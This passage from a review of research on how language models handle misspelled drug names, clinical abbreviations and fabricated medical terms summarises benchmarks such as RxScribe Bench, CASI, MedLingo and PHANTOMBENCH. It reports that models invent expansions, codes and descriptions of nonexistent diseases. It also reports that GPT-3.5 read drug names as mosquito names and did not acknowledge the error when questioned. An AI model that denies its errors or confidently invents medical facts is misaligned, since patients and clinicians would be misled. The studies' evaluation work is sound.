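Typos and homophones did comparatively little harm, and the difference between them was negligible. Removing words did more harm, probably because a misspelled word still keeps some of its letters. In 56% of a larger set of 270 comparisons, the score rose or stayed within 5% of the original. It fell by more than half in 15 of the 270, and 12 of those involved the GPT model.

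Some of the gains are less reassuring because they came from losing important information. One abstract described cancer of the gallbladder, and its label in the dataset was "digestive system disease". The model classified the undamaged abstract as a neoplasm (a tumour), which is medically reasonable but counted as wrong. When the damage affected the most important words, such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the expected label and its score improved.

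The figures also provide little evidence about drug names in particular. Joshi's printed example is a question about how voxelotor, a drug for sickle cell disease, affected a patient. In the version with typos, "affect" and "discharge" are misspelled but "voxelotor" is not. In individual abstracts, Joshi found that damage to the key medical terms lowered performance, while damage to less critical words usually made no difference.

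The scoring of the question-and-answer task could also hide a substitution. Joshi scored the answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer with "clonidine" in place of "Klonopin" that otherwise matched the reference word for word would lose only a few points, although it would be about the wrong drug.

*Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) describes a similar test that adds one to four typos to each question from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. A model passes if it interprets the question correctly and chooses the right answer. This is a sensible test of tolerance for typos, but misspelled terms are easier to interpret in exam questions than in a patient's message, because exam questions describe the case at length and the answer options can point to the intended word.

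### Typing style can change medical advice

A typo can affect the answer even if the model understands every word. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should make no medical difference. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more colourful, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and put everything in capitals or in lower case. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit.

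The researchers tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models (70 billion and 8 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a 20-billion-parameter medical model. They recorded whether each reply said that the patient should manage the problem at home, that they should see a clinician, and that they needed a resource such as a laboratory test. Because a model may answer differently when it gets the same message twice, the researchers measured how often this happened with unaltered messages and counted only the additional changes in answers to altered messages.

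The paper behind MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7–9% increase in how often the advice about managing at home changed, in either direction. Switches towards managing at home increased by about 5 percentage points on average, and by about 4 points in cases where clinicians' answers showed that the patient needed more care. The article loosely summarises the 7–9% as an increase in suggestions that patients manage their own condition.

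| Alteration | Change in either direction | Switch to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | +12.9 points | +6.5 points |
| All lower case | +6.0 points | +5.2 points |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Typos | +7.0 points | +1.0 point (could be chance) |

Typos alone made the advice less stable but did not clearly shift it towards staying at home. Mistaken switches rose by 1.8 points, but the margin of error was nearly as large. Colourful language, mostly added words such as "wow" and "really", had the biggest effect.

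These results don't show that a model misread the name of a drug. The researchers changed the form of the messages but left lists of medicines and earlier diagnoses intact. They inserted typos at a random 3% of positions, producing strings such as "feWw days" and "somekthing". A few typos may have changed the name of a symptom, but the researchers did not record whether the model mistook one word for another.

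The researchers also turned 1,333 exam and dermatology cases into conversations and other formats. Typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. Typing everything in capitals, with no misspellings, lowered it by 6.9 to 8.0 points, so the loss after typos can't be attributed simply to misidentified words. Capitals also change a word's tokens, so both effects may begin with the tokenizer. Human readers seem to be less affected. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, told MIT News that follow-up work had found models fragile to changes that don't affect clinicians. The group has since published *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) for comparing models with clinicians.

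### Handwritten prescriptions

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on images of 200 handwritten prescriptions from clinics in India. The models were asked to fill in a form with columns for each medicine's name as written, a corrected reading where the name needs it, and the active ingredient. Indian prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model must supply the ingredient from its own knowledge. Each model processed every image three times, for a total of 600 runs per model.

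The researchers sort fabrications into three tiers by how dangerous they are. In the most serious tier, which covers medication, the model either adds a row for a drug that isn't on the prescription or gives a wrong ingredient for a drug that is. An ingredient counts as fabricated only if it doesn't match any accepted answer for that row, so a correct inference isn't penalized. The second tier covers clinical details, such as an invented diagnosis or laboratory test, and the third covers administrative details, such as a doctor's registration number.

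The form also tests whether a model leaves a blank where it should. Human annotators marked 1,740 entries as hard to read but recoverable, and about 11,200 places as having nothing to read. These counts include dates, diagnoses and addresses as well as medicines. The last column of the table is the tier-one total divided by the number of runs.

| Model | Hard entries attempted | Credit earned on those attempts | Empty places left blank | Medication fabrications per run |
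|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 77.8% | 63.3% | 92.6% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 63.3% | 82.9% | 0.88 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 75.8% | 63.4% | 91.3% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.1% | 57.9% | 79.4% | 0.92 |

The models attempted roughly four in five of the hard entries and earned about 60% of the available credit on those attempts. Gemini and Claude attempted the most entries and also filled in the most places that should have been left blank. GPT-5.6 correctly left the most places blank but still had the most medication fabrications when naming ingredients.

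Wrong ingredients on real rows were more common than invented rows, although Somil and colleagues don't publish separate counts. Wrong ingredients are also more worrying for a pharmacist. An invented row may stand out when someone compares the form with the prescription, but a wrong ingredient appears beside a brand name that is on the prescription.

Somil and colleagues attribute most of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of drugs. That is probably right in many cases, since a model can read a local brand name correctly without knowing what the drug contains. But a model would make the same kind of error if it misread the brand as a similar one and correctly recalled the ingredient of that other drug. The published totals don't show how often this happened.

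A small trial shows both the benefit and the limits of asking users to confirm a reading. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes an app that reads handwritten prescriptions in Bangladesh and checks the medicines against each other. The app may not use a language model, but it too must either accept a reading or ask about it. It accepted incorrect readings of 2 of 89 lines without asking. One was Napa syrup, a Bangladeshi brand of paracetamol, which it mistook for a morphine product, and it then issued three false warnings about morphine.

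For less certain readings, the app suggested a name and asked the user to confirm it. The user rejected 18 of 28 suggestions, so most would have entered the record as errors if the app had made them silently. But the user also confirmed at least one wrong suggestion, accepting Relaxo (a brand of the muscle relaxant dantrolene) on a line that was for Rolac (a brand of the painkiller ketorolac). This user was the app's developer and knew that it made mistakes. A patient with less reason for suspicion might confirm more wrong suggestions.

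### Drug names read as mosquitoes

In a few answers to Yan and colleagues' questions about bowel disease, GPT-3.5 treated the names of commonly used drugs as the scientific names of mosquitoes. It did not acknowledge the error when the researchers questioned it further. They had asked their questions in order within one chat, so the earlier questions about bowel disease should have made a drug a far more likely reading than an insect.

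Yan and colleagues blame a lack of background knowledge and insufficient prompting. They don't suggest that the names were misspelled, so this looks more like a model attaching the wrong meaning to a correct term. A handful of answers from a 2023 model also can't show how often current models do this. A patient would probably notice an answer about mosquitoes, but an answer about the wrong bowel drug would be much harder to spot, and the model's denial shows that asking a model to check its own reading may not help.

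### Why a correct answer can hide the correction

No published study appears to have given models misspelled and look-alike drug names and recorded whether they told the user when they changed one. The closest is *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, which swapped brand and generic names, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, in medical exam questions. The models' scores fell by 1 to 10%, perhaps partly because they had seen the original questions in training. All the names were spelled correctly, so the study did not test spelling correction.

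Accuracy tests give silent and stated corrections the same mark. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions that contain a misspelled drug name, and each identifies the intended drug in 95 of them. The first model never mentions the correction and the second always does, but both score 95%. In the other five cases, the second model's users can see the wrong name and compare it with the one on the medicine's box, while the first model's users have nothing to alert them.

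The form in RxScribe Bench already collects some of the data such an experiment would need, because it records the name as written and the corrected reading in separate columns. Comparing the two columns would show how often each model changed a name and how often the change was right. The published scores, however, combine these columns with the rest of the medicine table.

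## Expanding clinical abbreviations

An abbreviation gives a language model less information than a misspelled drug name, because most of the letters are missing. If the abbreviation has several recorded meanings, the model has to choose the one that fits the context. PAC can mean post-anesthesia care (looking after patients as they wake from surgery), picture archiving and communication (the system that stores a hospital's scans) or premature atrial contraction (an early heartbeat). In "moved to PAC after her hip operation", only post-anesthesia care makes sense.

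Other abbreviations have no recorded meaning for a model to choose from. One is WOALS, which doctors and nurses submitted to Harshe and colleagues but nobody could explain. If a note reads "WOALS since Tuesday", a model could expand the abbreviation as "weakness of arms, legs and spine", a phrase invented for this example that fits every letter and sounds like a symptom.

Language models invent expansions mainly for abbreviations that have no common expansion in their training text. When many pages in that text link PAC to "post-anesthesia care", that phrase is far more probable than any new one, and a mistaken expansion will usually be another real meaning of PAC. WOALS has no such established expansion, but a model can still build one word by word, because the letters determine how each word begins and the surrounding sentence suggests a subject.

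Whether a meaning counts as recorded also depends on the model's training text. Every nurse on a ward may be able to explain a local abbreviation, but if it never appeared in that text, the model is no better able to expand it than WOALS.

### Test sets that always contain the answer

The standard test is the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), published in 2014. It has 500 snippets of real notes for each of 75 abbreviations, taken from four hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota. Each snippet has a label giving the abbreviation's intended meaning.

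Labelling by hand is slow, so larger datasets use reverse substitution. This method takes text that contains a full phrase, such as "physical therapy", replaces the phrase with its abbreviation and keeps the original wording as the answer. MeDAL, a set of 14.4 million articles that Aithal and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, applies the method to research abstracts. Researchers have since used MeDAL to create fabricated terms.

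CASI has two weaknesses that make models look better than they are. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) points out that a snippet can reveal the answer, for example by mentioning an "enterocutaneous fistula" shortly before an "EC fistula". Some meanings are also much more common than others. In a cleaned version of CASI, PT means physical therapy in 452 snippets, prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) in 22, posterior tibial in 21 and prothrombin in one. A program that always answered "physical therapy" would be right 91% of the time without reading the note. Jia and colleagues therefore kept at most 50 snippets for each meaning and dropped meanings that appeared only once or twice, which would reduce that program's score on PT to 54%.

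Neither repair lets CASI test whether a model invents meanings, because every abbreviation in it has a known answer. Reverse substitution has the same limit because it can only produce abbreviations that somebody has already paired with a phrase. A model that expands every string of capitals could score 100% on such a test and still invent a meaning for WOALS.

Multiple-choice scoring can count an invented expansion as correct. In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) let the model write its expansion freely, then matched it to the listed answer that shared the longest run of characters with it. Suppose the listed answers for RA are rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium and room air, and the model writes "renal arthritis", which is not a diagnosis. The longest match is with "rheumatoid arthritis", so the expansion is scored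 as correct if RA stood for that in the note.

How often the model invented expansions is unknown. In a later step, Agrawal and colleagues kept only outputs that shared at least five consecutive characters with a listed answer, and 97% qualified. The other 3% could include invented expansions, but also correct ones worded differently and abbreviations the model left unexpanded.

### Results from 2022

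Agrawal and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 41 of the CASI abbreviations, giving it each snippet with an instruction to expand the abbreviation. The model was 86% accurate, modestly better than the 79% achieved by always choosing the most common meaning. Its advantage was much larger on a score that gives rare and common meanings equal weight, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.69 on this measure, and always choosing the most common meaning scored 0.28.

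CASI is on the public web, so its answers might have been in GPT-3's training data. To check this, the researchers picked 50 other abbreviations from the same notes, for which CASI has no labels. The model expanded 47 of them correctly. Two of the 47 were typing errors: SMIV for SIMV, a setting on a breathing machine, and AVG for ABG, an arterial blood gas test. The model expanded the intended abbreviations, and the researchers counted both answers as correct. Both are silent corrections, and the second is riskier because AVG is also a real abbreviation for arteriovenous graft, a connection that surgeons create for dialysis. Of the three failures, one was plainly wrong, one had two of its three words right, and the last was for an abbreviation whose meaning the annotator did not know, which was the closest the experiment came to testing an abbreviation without a recorded meaning.

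*Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google model with 80 billion parameters, trained to rewrite a whole passage with every abbreviation spelled out. The researchers made the training examples by replacing full terms on health-related web pages with their abbreviations, using a dictionary of 3,758 abbreviations and 5,794 abbreviation–meaning pairs. On four test sets, the model correctly found and expanded 92.1% to 97.0% of the abbreviations.

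The researchers also compared the model with groups of three people on 30 short passages that clinicians had written for the study. They told participants to expand only the abbreviations they were reasonably confident about.

| Who expanded the text | Abbreviations attempted | Attempts that were right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 34.9% | 82.8% | 28.6% |
| Lay people using Google | 82.9% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
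| Medical students | 91.3% | 97.1% | 88.7% |
| Physicians | 92.4% | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Model | 98.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% |

The last column is roughly the product of the two before it, so leaving an abbreviation unexpanded lowers the total as much as expanding it wrongly. Kalai and colleagues criticise this kind of scoring because it rewards guessing. If the physicians had attempted as many abbreviations as the model and kept their own accuracy, their total would have been 0.984 × 0.960, or 94.5%, which would close about two-thirds of the gap with the model. Some of the abbreviations they left unexpanded were trivial, such as "cm" for centimetre.

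The model's attempt rate was high partly because Rajkomar and colleagues deliberately pushed it to expand more abbreviations. Larger versions at first left more abbreviations unexpanded, possibly because the answers for about half of the training passages left other abbreviations unchanged. To counter this, the researchers fed the output back into the model until it stopped changing, then continued from the model's second-choice output if its probability was above a threshold. This suits abbreviations with a known meaning, but it would make the model less likely to leave an unknown one unchanged, which is the safer response.

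Rajkomar and colleagues report that, for strings the writers intended as abbreviations, every expansion the model produced came from the training dictionary. That is good evidence against the model inventing expansions, but the tests also relied on the dictionary. The researchers made two of the four test sets by reverse substitution, using the dictionary to replace full terms with abbreviations. They also cut a third set, CASI, from 37,502 snippets to 23,260 by removing abbreviation-expansion pairs that the dictionary lacked. In a fairer test, a physician graded the model's expansions of abbreviations that the writers of real notes had typed themselves. Of the 154 expansions graded from each of two hospital collections, 95.5% and 97.4% were correct. The researchers do not settle whether a model should expand rare abbreviations at a known error rate or not attempt them.

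### How often a model has seen the abbreviation

The next advance was to examine the training text. Jia and colleagues studied models trained on public collections of web text, which let them count how often an abbreviation appeared there with its clinical meaning.

A simple count would mislead, because a page with both "CA" and "cancer" may be about cancer rates in California. The researchers therefore counted the documents that contained both the abbreviation and its expansion, took a sample of up to 500 and had GPT-4o judge whether each one really used the abbreviation in that sense. They then scaled the total by the share that did:

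estimated documents = documents containing both × share of the sample with the right meaning

In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 documents contained both "CA" and "cancer", and 300 of 500 sampled documents used CA to mean cancer, the estimated number using it that way would be 10,000 × 0.6, or 6,000. A page can use "fx" for fracture without ever writing "fracture", so for some abbreviations the researchers made a second estimate from documents that contained the abbreviation alone, and used the higher of the two.

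On the balanced version of CASI, models were more accurate on meanings that appeared more often in the training text. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models and text collections. With uncorrected counts, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.66.

Web pages and hospital notes use different shorthand, which is a problem for medicine. Jia and colleagues built a second test, MedLingo, from 100 pieces of jargon in an American hospital's discharge notes, with just enough context to make each question answerable. They compared how often each term appeared in those notes with its estimated frequency in Dolma, one of the web collections.

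| Abbreviation | Meaning | Estimated documents in Dolma | Uses in the hospital's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test (of coordination) | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile (no fever), vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| ppx | prophylaxis (prevention) | 594 | 20,231 |
| EOMI | extraocular (eye) movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| GBM | glioblastoma (a brain tumour) | 204,479 | 1,824 |

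Across all 100 items, the correlation between the two counts was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. The abbreviation AVSS is used routinely in that hospital but is nearly absent from the web, and every model compared except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

An abbreviation's meaning can also vary with the kind of web page. BM can mean bone marrow or breast milk. Of the documents that used it for bone marrow, 92% were research publications, while 56% of those that used it for breast milk came from patient forums. A developer who kept the research publications but filtered out the forums would remove much of the evidence that BM can mean breast milk.

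### Exceptions, and the effect of size

Models expanded some abbreviations much more or less accurately than their frequency would predict. Jia and colleagues compared results for several of these across four sizes of the original Llama (2023). They treat all four models as trained on the same text, so differences in accuracy should reflect model size.

| Abbreviation and meaning | Estimated documents | Accuracy at 7 billion parameters | Accuracy at 65 billion |
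|---|---|---|---|
| PAC, post-anesthesia care | 25 | 60% | 89% |
| PAC, premature atrial contraction | 200 | 72% | 98% |
| AMA, advanced maternal age | 844 | 0% | 94% |
| ASA, aminosalicylic acid | 2,630 | 0% | 33% |
| DC, discharge | 29,024 | 31% | 72% |
| OP, operative | 167,626 | 28% | 40% |

The smallest model did well at expanding PAC as post-anesthesia care, given that it had perhaps 25 documents to learn from, and accuracy still rose by 29 points with model size. OLMo, another 7-billion-parameter model, did unexpectedly well on this meaning and on picture archiving and communication, which is also rare. Bigger models seem to learn more from a few examples, but size doesn't help with every abbreviation. Accuracy on MP, for the metatarsophalangeal joints of the toes, fell from 70% to 58% as model size increased.

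The failures seem to occur when an abbreviation has another, more common meaning. AMA in a hospital note more often means "against medical advice", and ASA usually means aspirin. Thousands of documents that use one meaning help little if far more use the other, which suggests that relative frequency matters as well as the raw count. Jia and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the noisy-channel formula predicts this pattern when the context is weak. The ASA error could do harm, because one form of aminosalicylic acid treats ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease that aspirin-like painkillers can aggravate.

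### Where results stand in 2025 and 2026

On MedLingo, Llama's 7-billion-parameter model scored 54% and its 65-billion-parameter model scored 71%. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter successor from late 2024, scored 83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from the same year, scored 96%. Jia and colleagues did not run Claude on CASI because Claude's training data might have contained the test.

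Extra medical training had mixed effects. MeLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, scored 84%, compared with 61% for the original. However, its extra training included notes from the hospital that supplied MedLingo's jargon. OpenBioLLM, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, scored 80%, slightly below the ordinary model's 83%.

Hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company may prefer a small model that runs on their own computers. In March 2026, Aithal and colleagues tested several small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on sentences from research abstracts. The best general model, Mistral 7B, scored about 0.66 on expansion when it also had to find the abbreviation. Versions with extra medical training reached about 0.81 when told which abbreviation to expand.

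These scores measure how many words an expansion shares with the reference, not how many answers are correct. "Metatarsophalangeal joint" shares one of its two words with "metacarpophalangeal joint", although the first is in the foot and the second in the hand. The sentences were also not very ambiguous. The 1,103 abbreviations had only 1,323 meanings between them, and in about 90% of the sentences the right answer was the abbreviation's most common meaning in the set. The models did not have a list of these meanings, so they probably struggled mostly because they didn't know the expansion, rather than because they had to choose between several.

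The models' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, reaching 98% for some completely wrong expansions. In one example, the medical model MedGemma had to interpret "SP" in a sentence that compared it with emergency department staff. Its reasoning sensibly ended without a definite expansion. But the system's final output is a single expansion with a confidence score, so users may not see this kind of doubt.

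Research abstracts are also an easier source than hospital notes. In *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives*, Chopard, Corcoran and Spasić (2024) trained a network on abstracts with artificial abbreviations. It scored 95% when it chose meanings in other abstracts, but 74% when they used it to help compile a list of meanings from radiology reports. The second task is harder because the program had to find the candidate meanings as well, so only part of the drop can be due to the change from abstracts to radiology reports.

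### Turning abbreviations into codes

Software often needs a code rather than an expansion. SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary that gives each medical concept a number, such as 233604007 for pneumonia, so that computer systems can exchange records. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to assign these codes to phrases in 68 discharge summaries. They counted a code as hallucinated if it was not in the March 2025 American release.

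Each model was tested under four conditions. In one, the phrases were already marked and the model only had to supply the codes. In two others, the model had to find the phrases itself, reporting their exact position in one condition and their wording in the other. In the last, a search program found the five SNOMED CT concepts closest to each phrase, and the model picked one. The ranges in the table run from the best of the three models to the worst.

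| Condition | Share of all codes that did not exist | Share of distinct codes that broke the format |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases marked in advance | 13.6–19.3% | 34.1–51.5% |
| Model finds phrases, gives positions | 12.2–18.8% | 18.7–54.5% |
| Model finds phrases, gives wording | 10.9–17.8% | 24.8–34.1% |
| Model chooses from five retrieved codes | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% |

The two columns differ so much mainly because they count repeated codes differently. Suppose a model outputs ten real codes nine times each and ten invented codes once each. Invented codes make up 10% of its 100 outputs but 50% of its 20 distinct codes. The 18–54% range is a share of distinct codes, so it doesn't mean that up to half of the entries in a patient's record would be false.

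The codes in the last column do not exist, and most also break the SNOMED CT format. The final digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the others, and in most conditions it was wrong in over 99% of the hallucinated codes. According to the paper's conclusion, about a third of the erroneous codes broke the format, but its tables imply that nearly all did. For example, when Opus had to give the wording of each phrase, 24.9% of its distinct codes did not exist and 24.8% broke the format.

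The prompt for marked phrases required a code for every phrase, with no option to abstain. The prompt that asked for positions let the model write nine zeros if it was uncertain, yet the share of non-existent codes was about the same. The conditions also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that letting the model abstain has little effect on that share.

### Why blood tests drew so many invented codes

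Most of the phrases with the highest rates of invented codes were short abbreviations, many from routine blood tests. They included WBC (white blood cells), AnGap (the anion gap, a measure of the blood's salt balance), and MCV, MCH, MCHC and RDW, which all describe red blood cells. All three models often invented codes for the same few abbreviations.

Born and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but their data count against two obvious explanations, a lack of suitable codes and the rarity of the concepts. In the condition with marked phrases, all of the 100 worst phrases for each model had a code in the reference labels. A concept's frequency in 100,000 discharge summaries had almost no relation to how often the models invented a code for it (a correlation of −0.04).

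That second result does not necessarily contradict the link between frequency and accuracy that Jia and colleagues found, because one team counted concepts in hospital records and the other counted abbreviations in web text. Jia and colleagues' comparison suggests that the first count is a poor predictor of the second.

A more likely explanation is that web pages rarely show SNOMED CT codes beside these abbreviations. The codes are arbitrary, so a model that has rarely seen one has no pattern to work from. Laboratories commonly use another coding system, LOINC, and GPT-5.2 often gave LOINC codes although the prompt asked for SNOMED CT. For MCV, it sometimes gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code, and sometimes a LOINC code for tumour size. The Claude models more often produced numbers that resembled SNOMED CT codes or had once been valid.

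If this is right, the models could probably have expanded MCV correctly as mean corpuscular volume, the average size of a red blood cell, while inventing its code. A model can also attach a valid code to the wrong expansion. For example, it might read SBP as systolic blood pressure when the clinician meant spontaneous bacterial peritonitis (an infection of the fluid in the abdomen), and attach a code for blood pressure. A program that checks codes against the official list would reject the invented code but accept the blood pressure code, which puts a false statement in the patient's record.

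Retrieval removed nearly all the invented codes, but it did not solve the problem of choosing the right one. With retrieved candidates, Opus's output overlapped with the reference labels by 14.6%, compared with 50.5% for KIRI, a dictionary-based program trained for this task. With the phrases marked in advance but no retrieval, Opus's overlap was 12.4%. The overlap score gives rare concepts the same weight as common ones. Counted phrase by phrase, Opus matched the reference code for 45.3% of the marked phrases, and some of its misses were close, such as a broader concept than the reference. The comparison is also biased because the researchers work for a company that sells coding software and used its product to label much of the test set, which they acknowledge. This makes the accuracy figures less reliable than the counts of non-existent codes, which depend only on the official list.

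*ACE-ICD* (2025) uses open models to expand acronyms, creating extra training data for programs that assign diagnosis codes. Its developers say the method is not for direct clinical use without expert oversight.

### From a wrong expansion to wrong advice

Patients read expansions as ordinary sentences, without a code that anyone could check. Even a rewrite that gets every abbreviation right can change the facts. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of a note that begins "45 ftm pt", presumably meaning a 45-year-old female-to-male patient. Their model turned this into "45 female to male patients", changing one person's age into a number of people, an error that a patient would probably notice.

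The confusion over SBP would be harder to notice. Suppose a man with cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, goes home with two daily tablets. Carvedilol, which many people take for high blood pressure, lowers the pressure in the veins around his liver. Ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, protects him from another bout of spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, which can be fatal. He pastes one line of his discharge summary, "Cont. SBP ppx daily, no stop date," into a chatbot and asks what it means.

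The chatbot reads SBP as systolic blood pressure and replies, "Keep taking your daily tablet to prevent high blood pressure." The patient knows carvedilol as a blood-pressure drug, so he assumes it is the tablet in question. He now has no instruction to stay on ciprofloxacin, and most courses of antibiotics are short, so he asks whether he needs more when the box is empty. The chatbot has no reason in the conversation so far to connect the antibiotic with "no stop date", and it tells him that people normally stop ciprofloxacin once the course is finished. That is true of antibiotics in general, but he loses his protection against spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, the infection that SBP stood for here.

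The patient is invented, but models do have trouble with abbreviations like these. Jia and colleagues list the peritonitis meaning of SBP among those that OLMo got wrong unusually often, given how common they are, and "ppx" appears far more in hospital notes than on web pages. A stronger model would probably choose the right meaning if it saw the whole summary, which mentions cirrhosis and ciprofloxacin. The man pasted only the line that puzzled him, so the model didn't have those words to correct its reading.

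## Invented meanings for terms that do not exist

A made-up term has no correct meaning, unlike SBP in the case of the man with cirrhosis, who received a wrong meaning. If a patient asks how doctors treat "Helkand disease", which researchers made up, any treatment the model describes is invented.

Fabricated terms are convenient for testing. Grading an answer about a real but obscure disease requires checking every claim against the medical literature. When researchers have invented the disease, they only need to see whether the model describes it, though they have differed on what counts as describing it.

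### One false detail in a patient's case

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes (short accounts of fictional patients), which physicians validated. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The vignettes came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models answered under three conditions, giving 5,400 answers, or 300 per model in each condition, so the 300 vignettes seem to include both versions.

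An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail. Without a warning in the prompt, the models hallucinated in about 50% to 82% of answers, and slightly more often with short vignettes than with long ones.

Thompson (2025), in *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*, reports that one model described "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, a stiff neck and headaches. "Helkand disease" was described as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food. Other vignettes mentioned a "cardiac spiral sign" and a blood test called "serum neurostatin".

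Such answers are dangerous partly because they make medical sense. Fever, a stiff neck and headache are classic signs of meningitis, which needs treatment within hours. Someone with those symptoms who had misheard a diagnosis might find that the description fits and see no reason to call a doctor.

In the second condition, the prompt included a one-line warning. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes it as a reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. The researchers, whom Thompson quotes, say it instructed the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5 and counted the answers that adopted or elaborated on the fabrication.

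| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six earlier models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. The warning removed a third of the inventions on average, but 57% of GPT-4o's and 88% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 could apparently avoid inventing meanings for most of the fabricated details but did not do so by default. The rate without the warning therefore partly reflects a model's default behavior, as well as its knowledge. The warning might also make models treat real tests and diseases as suspect, which these rates do not measure.

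The third condition set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. This brought no significant improvement. If inventions came mainly from chance, removing it should have reduced them, so for many vignettes an invented explanation was probably the model's most likely answer.

### Making 60,000 terms out of real ones

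Writing plausible terms by hand is slow, and a made-up term stops being a fair test once it has spread on the web. This happened with bixonimania, a fake eye condition that ChatGPT could suggest to people with sore eyes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) wrote a program that can produce any number of new terms by recombining real ones. It collects the words from a list of real terms and adds blends of pairs of them, cutting each word where a common prefix or suffix begins or ends. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". The program then replaces half of the words in a real term with words from this enlarged list, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The medical results include "levamisole dermatitis", "hemophilia lymphoma" and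 "Convulorrhea". For named entities such as events and conferences, the program joins a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".

The program then searches for each candidate in a version of Dolma with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Dolma is the web collection that Jia and colleagues used to count abbreviations. The program tries four styles of capitalisation and discards any candidate with an exact match. This left 62,411 concepts, of which 36,901 are terms and the rest named entities. Lists of medical vocabulary supplied 30,275 of the terms, so nearly half of the set is medical. Two people rated a sample for plausibility, and their ratings of the fabricated terms did not differ significantly from those of rare real ones.

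A phrase without a match may still have a meaning. Levamisole is a drug that can damage the skin, so a dermatologist would probably understand "levamisole dermatitis". If a model explained it as skin inflammation caused by levamisole, the answer would be sensible, but the scoring would count it as a hallucination unless it included a caveat. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of their concepts may exist and that the collection, which ends in 2023, lacks newer terms.

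They define the hallucination rate (HR) as the share of answers that do not abstain:

HR = (1/N) × Σ 1[Abstain(rᵢ) = False]

N is the number of answers and rᵢ is the answer to question i. The sum counts the answers that do not abstain, since the expression after the Σ equals 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. If a model explains 350 of 1,000 fabricated terms, its rate is 35%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer as abstaining or not. On a sample of 120 answers, it matched the human annotators at least as well as they matched one another.

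### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

Jung and Gonen asked whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. The first question leaves open whether the concept exists, while the others assume that it does. Across the whole set, six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters accepted an average of 16.2% of the concepts as real when asked directly, but explained 33.4% when asked what they meant.

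A wider range of models answered questions about 1,060 of the terms: 500 medical, 500 scientific and 60 legal. The table shows hallucination rates for some of these models.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.83% | 35.00% | 2.26% | 15.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.74% | 33.21% | 20.85% | 19.34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.06% | 54.77% | 55.01% | 72.68% |
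| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.35% | 66.96% | 43.08% | 58.97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.30% | 87.26% | 69.25% | 85.28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.34% | 26.42% | 0.94% | 3.58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.91% | 9.06% | 3.87% | 3.21% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 30 of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained 371 when asked what they meant. So it explained at least 341 terms that it did not accept as real. How often a model explains nonexistent terms is more relevant to patients, because they rarely ask whether a drug exists.

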